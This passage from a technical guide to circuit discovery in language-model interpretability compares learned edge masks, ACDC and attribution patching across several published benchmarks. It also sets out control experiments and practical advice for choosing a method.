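2. **Randomize the weights.** Shuffle the trained values within each weight matrix, and train a mask on the shuffled network to reproduce the original model's predictions. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the weights, which matters: Ramanujan and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.95% to 73.3% when they drew the random weights from a different distribution with the same variance. If the shuffled network can also do the task, the gates have enough freedom to build it.

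3. **Randomize the labels.** Return to the trained model and choose a fixed winner at random for each pair of names, whoever gives the drink. Train a mask to produce these answers. Hewitt and Liang introduced similar control tasks for probes in 2019. Then train another mask to name the giver every time. If masks of the same size succeed on new prompts, success on the real task is weak evidence that the model works that way. These controls need a loss on the assigned answers, so run the real task with that loss too.

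4. **Change the prompts.** Test the circuit on new names, new templates and paraphrases, and include prompts that the model gets wrong. Then repeat the search on the paraphrases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and how an explanation that looks faithful on the original examples can fail on others.

5. **Remove the circuit from the full model.** Remove its edges in one run and its whole components in another, to catch contributions that the model normally cancels. Compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, checks that removal destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of equal size is unfaithful. The second check is a low bar, because a trained mask would beat a random one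 even on an untrained network.

6. **Intervene and compare with the predictions.** Suppose the circuit contains a head that is meant to tell later heads which name appears twice. Replace its output with its output on the prompt where Mary gives the drink, and check whether the later heads now suppress "Mary" instead of "John". Do this in the full model, with nothing else ablated, as well as in the circuit. Use whole outputs from real prompts rather than learned directions, so that a dormant pathway is less likely to produce the effect. Also swap parts that should not matter. Report how often the answer changes as predicted and how often it stays the same when it should, which are the two measures that Gupta and colleagues used to train and check their known circuits.

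## Choosing between learned masks, greedy search and attribution

Learned masks, greedy search and attribution patching all return a set of edges, so researchers can score the resulting circuits on the same prompts. Learned masks come first in several small published comparisons, but attribution comes first in the largest one.

### Comparisons on a few tasks

In the comparison described earlier, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did slightly better than node masks when both used the KL divergence, but that the masks did better on IOI and greater-than when both used the task's own score. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this study to explain why they left node masks out of their experiments, saying that masks did much worse than ACDC. That overstates the result, because ACDC's lead was small and depended on the objective.

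Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and plain attribution patching on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Every circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, and every run used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
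| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

If the full model were certain of the right name, a KL divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit typically gives that name a probability of 78%. A divergence of 0.92 would mean 40%, and 3.47 would mean 3%. An even guess between the two names would have a divergence of 0.69, so both ACDC and attribution patching did worse than guessing.

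The times depend on how each method uses its examples. ACDC tests every edge on every example, so doubling the examples roughly doubles the time. At the same rate, ACDC would take nearly four months on 100,000 examples. Attribution patching also processes every example, but takes only about a tenth of a second on each. Edge Pruning's time hardly changes with more examples, because it runs a fixed number of training steps.

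Edge Pruning is therefore the fastest method with 100,000 examples, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. But this advantage matters little in practice, because attribution patching did no better with 100,000 examples than with 200, which took it only 21 seconds.

Edge Pruning's lead also depends on the task. On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match an ACDC circuit that used 3.2%. On IOI with a single template and on gendered pronouns, the methods were about equally faithful at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simple enough for estimates that consider one edge at a time to work well.

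Li and Janson compared their method for learning masks, uniform gradient sampling, with ACDC, attribution patching and hard concrete masks on IOI and greater-than, using four kinds of ablation. Their method had the lowest loss at every circuit size on both tasks with all four kinds of ablation. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, it found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.22. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence, and its divergence was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of about the same size.

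The comparison under optimal ablation is less fair, because ACDC and attribution patching had to choose their edges using counterfactual values, while the mask methods learned their edges and replacement constants together.

### Results with zero ablation

Yu and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small by setting every removed edge to zero. The table shows each circuit's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of edges it kept. DiscoGP also removed more than 94% of the weights, while the other methods removed none.

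| Task | ACDC | Attribution patching | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 83.3% (6.5%) | 89.3% (4.9%) | 88.4% (6.6%) | 98.5% (3.9%) |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 81.0% (6.3%) | 95.3% (8.7%) | 87.9% (2.8%) | 99.7% (1.9%) |
| "this sketch" or "this sketches" | 85.3% (7.4%) | 85.7% (9.8%) | 83.7% (2.3%) | 95.3% (1.9%) |
| the same, irregular nouns | 62.7% (6.6%) | 60.0% (8.9%) | 67.1% (2.5%) | 95.8% (1.7%) |
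| the same, with an adjective | 82.4% (7.0%) | 83.5% (9.9%) | 50.3% (7.1%) | 95.5% (5.7%) |
| the same, both changes | 50.2% (9.5%) | 60.7% (6.9%) | 56.3% (12.9%) | 95.1% (6.2%) |
| IOI | 51.6% (2.5%) | 58.3% (3.5%) | 100% (3.0%) | 100% (2.0%) |
| Facts | 1.0% (5.4%) | 0.9% (5.9%) | 90.4% (3.0%) | 93.1% (2.9%) |

Both masks are far ahead on IOI and facts. Edge Pruning trails attribution patching on five of the six grammar tasks. In two of those, attribution patching kept three to four times as many edges, which could easily account for the difference.

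For nouns with an adjective, Edge Pruning kept 7.1% of the edges and did no better than guessing. Without an adjective, it reached 83.7% with 2.3% of the edges, so circuit size doesn't explain the poor result. Nor does a single unlucky run, because these figures are averages over five runs. Unsuitable settings are a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues describe the published Edge Pruning code as equivalent to their own method without weight pruning, and it is unclear whether they tuned Edge Pruning separately for each task.

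ACDC and attribution patching were at a different disadvantage because they had not used zeros to choose their edges. Yu and colleagues let both methods keep more edges than DiscoGP to help them, but extra edges don't correct this mismatch. The two methods' near-zero scores on facts are weak evidence of how well either works under the ablation it was designed for.

### The largest comparison

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its two metrics are CPR, which measures how well a circuit does the task, and CMD, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model. To compute them, Mueller and colleagues give every edge an importance score and use these scores to build circuits of several sizes.

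The best method overall was a refined form of attribution patching that uses *integrated gradients*. Plain attribution patching measures the gradient once, on the real prompt. The refined method measures it at $Z$ points between the counterfactual prompt's embeddings and the real prompt's, and scores an edge by

$$(\tilde u - u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{input } k}.$$

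MIB uses $Z = 5$, so the method still needs little compute. Averaging can help when the gradient on the real prompt is misleading. In the OR network described earlier, each head's gradient is zero when both heads are fully on. Both heads are weaker partway to the counterfactual, and the output starts to respond to each of them, so neither head's average gradient is zero.

These are some of the CMD scores, where 0 is best:

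| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Gemma-2 2B | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Each edge measured separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
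| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

The mask does as well as attribution on IOI but much worse on the colour questions, where the model picks an object's colour from four options. The mask has no scores for the two larger models because it needed too much memory. Measuring each edge separately took too long on those models.

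Separate measurements beat attribution, which only estimates them, on GPT-2 small but were far worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the separate measurements to save time, which they suggest may explain the poor result on Qwen. The method also judges each edge alone, as attribution does.

Newer attribution methods haven't changed this picture much. In their 2026 study of MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues tested a method called RelP on MIB. RelP holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at their current values during the backward pass, so it needs only one pass. On Llama-3.1 8B, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average CMD of 0.08 over five tasks, while integrated gradients over inputs had 0.10. RelP's advantage in CMD therefore comes from the smaller models. The study didn't include masks in this comparison.

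### Why the rankings differ

A large part of the disagreement probably comes from circuit size. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, joins the points with straight lines and computes the area. This gives the sizes very unequal weights:

| Share of edges kept | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% together | 3.4% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
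| 100% | 25% |

Attribution patching, both versions of integrated gradients and the mask all have a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Their equal scores are weak evidence that they find equally good small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034, which also rounds to 0.03. For comparison, a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge would have a CMD of 0.75, which is what random scores get on GPT-2 small.

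In the other studies, masks did best on small circuits. Li and Janson's 385-edge circuit has 1.2% of the model's edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits with 3.4%. Attribution patching could fail at those sizes and still do well on MIB. A result from Gu and colleagues fits this explanation. With 6% of the edges on IOI, attribution patching had a logit difference of 3.13 and Edge Pruning had 3.48, a much smaller gap than the one in KL divergence at 3.4%. However, the two studies also used different scores, so circuit size may not fully explain the difference.

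MIB's scoring weights also make the test harder for a learned mask. Circuits with 20% or 50% of the edges account for three fifths of the score, and a mask trained to keep 2% may rank edges poorly for circuits that much larger.

The comparison also depends on the score used. Bhaskar and colleagues judged circuits by KL divergence, which Edge Pruning, unlike attribution patching, minimizes directly. But Edge Pruning also had the best logit or probability differences on all four of their language tasks, so the match between loss and score doesn't fully explain its lead.

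The choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of two methods when only one of them searches under the test conditions, as in the zero-ablation results. Li and Janson's results make this mismatch a less likely explanation for the general success of masks, because their mask also beat ACDC and attribution patching when those methods searched with the same mean, resampled or counterfactual values as the test.

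Testing on the training prompts inflates scores but may not change how the methods rank. Yu and colleagues' figures for facts come from the training prompts. Averaged over the 12 kinds of facts, accuracy fell from 90% on those prompts to about 72% on held-out prompts for Edge Pruning, and from 93% to about 78% for DiscoGP. ACDC and attribution patching stayed near 1%. The amount of training data may matter more. MIB has 10,000 training prompts for IOI but only 110 for the colour questions, where the mask did badly. Overfitting to so few prompts could explain the poor result, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

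Tuning is the hardest factor to rule out. In all three studies where a mask won, the researchers had developed that mask method themselves. Conmy and colleagues also developed ACDC, which won their comparison. MIB is more independent because it has fixed data and a private test set, but two of its authors, Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, also helped develop integrated gradients over inputs. Attribution has few settings to tune, so its results are less likely to get worse when someone else runs it. A mask has learning rates, targets and schedules, and poor choices of these can ruin its result.

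### Starting a mask from attribution scores

Combining the methods could give a mask some of attribution's speed. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used attribution scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's gates:

1. Score every edge by integrated gradients over inputs, and ignore the sign.
2. Rank the edges within each layer, and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1.
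3. Convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, with an average that matches a chosen starting sparsity of 80%, 90% or 95%.
4. Find the hard concrete parameters that correspond to those probabilities, and train from there for 1,000 steps.

Using ranks prevents a few very large attribution scores from dominating the starting mask.

The trained gates lie between 0 and 1, so they show how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or harms the right answer. Mondorf and colleagues restored this information in one of two ways. They either reused the signs of the attribution scores or took new signs from the gradient of a metric with respect to each gate. They also averaged the signed mask scores with those from three attribution methods. These are the results on MIB's private test set:

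| Method | Average CMD | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 small | CPR, IOI, Qwen | CPR, colour questions, Qwen | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from attribution | 0.04 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of three attribution methods | 0.04 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

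Training a mask from attribution scores raised the average CPR by 0.16 but did not improve the CMD. Nearly all of the CPR gain came from IOI in GPT-2 small. Averaging all four methods gave the highest CPR on every task (tied on one) and the same average CMD as integrated gradients alone.

Much of the mask's high CPR may come from the signs. On the public test set, the mask of Mondorf and colleagues scored 2.22 for IOI in GPT-2 small, while uniform gradient sampling scored 0.97 in the original benchmark. Researchers can use the signs to select the helpful edges after training, so a KL-trained mask can also score well on CPR.

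Mondorf and colleagues don't report Edge Pruning with its usual starting values, so we can't tell from their results how much the attribution scores contributed. They also tuned the mask by searching a grid of 17,496 possible settings on validation data and choosing the settings with the best combination of CMD and CPR. The total compute therefore includes this search as well as the 1,000 training steps of the final run.

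*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* covers this entry and seven other methods from three teams. Nikankin and colleagues had the best CMD scores. They kept attribution but changed how they selected edges. They recomputed the scores on random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. They then reserved part of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest with the edges that had the largest effects in either direction. Their CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, where integrated gradients had 0.14.

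Differences this small between methods are hard to interpret, because changing the test set shifts scores by a similar amount. Integrated gradients over inputs had an average CMD of 0.04 on the public test set and 0.03 on the private one. The shared task's summary lists this method's public scores beside the new entries' private scores, so the new entries look slightly better in CMD there than in Mondorf and colleagues' own table.

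### Discarding edges first

In the other combination, described earlier, Gu and colleagues used attribution patching to discard low-scoring edges before running Edge Pruning. This cut the time on IOI by 46%, while the logit difference fell only from 3.48 to 3.42. Attribution patching on its own took four seconds, so it adds almost nothing to the running time.

If the 46% reduction on GPT-2 small carries over to larger models, it would save about 515 of the roughly 1,120 GPU-hours that each CodeLlama-13B mask took. Removing edges may not reduce memory use much, though, because Edge Pruning stores the output of every component that still has an outgoing edge.

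### Which method to use

For most projects, attribution is the sensible first step because it takes seconds or minutes and needs almost no tuning. The researcher can build a circuit of the required size, run it on held-out prompts and measure its KL divergence and accuracy. A learned mask is needed only if the circuit isn't faithful enough, and the attribution scores can then serve as the mask's starting values.

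*Model size and memory.* Learning an edge mask on a model the size of GPT-2 small takes under an hour on one large GPU. The node masks of Haider and colleagues need about a fifth of Edge Pruning's memory. For a model with several billion parameters, edge masks require many GPUs, so the practical choices on a single GPU are attribution for edges or a node mask for components.

With about a hundred prompts, a mask may overfit, so attribution is safer unless held-out results show otherwise. With thousands of prompts, or many templates, a mask can learn from the extra data without taking much longer to train. Extra prompts did not improve attribution patching on IOI, and ACDC becomes too slow beyond a few hundred prompts.

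The case for a learned mask is strongest when the circuit must be both very small and faithful to the full model's predictions, as with circuits that keep 1% to 3% of the edges on IOI. Attribution is usually enough for ranking edges, or for finding circuits that can keep 10% or more of them. If the circuit must work with everything else set to zero, the search should use zeros too. Only masks have given good results on IOI and facts under that condition.

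ACDC is hard to justify on GPT-2 small, where it took almost seven times as long as Edge Pruning with 200 examples and found a less faithful circuit. It is still reasonable for models with a few hundred or a few thousand edges, where testing every edge takes little compute and a single threshold is easier to set than a mask's training schedule.
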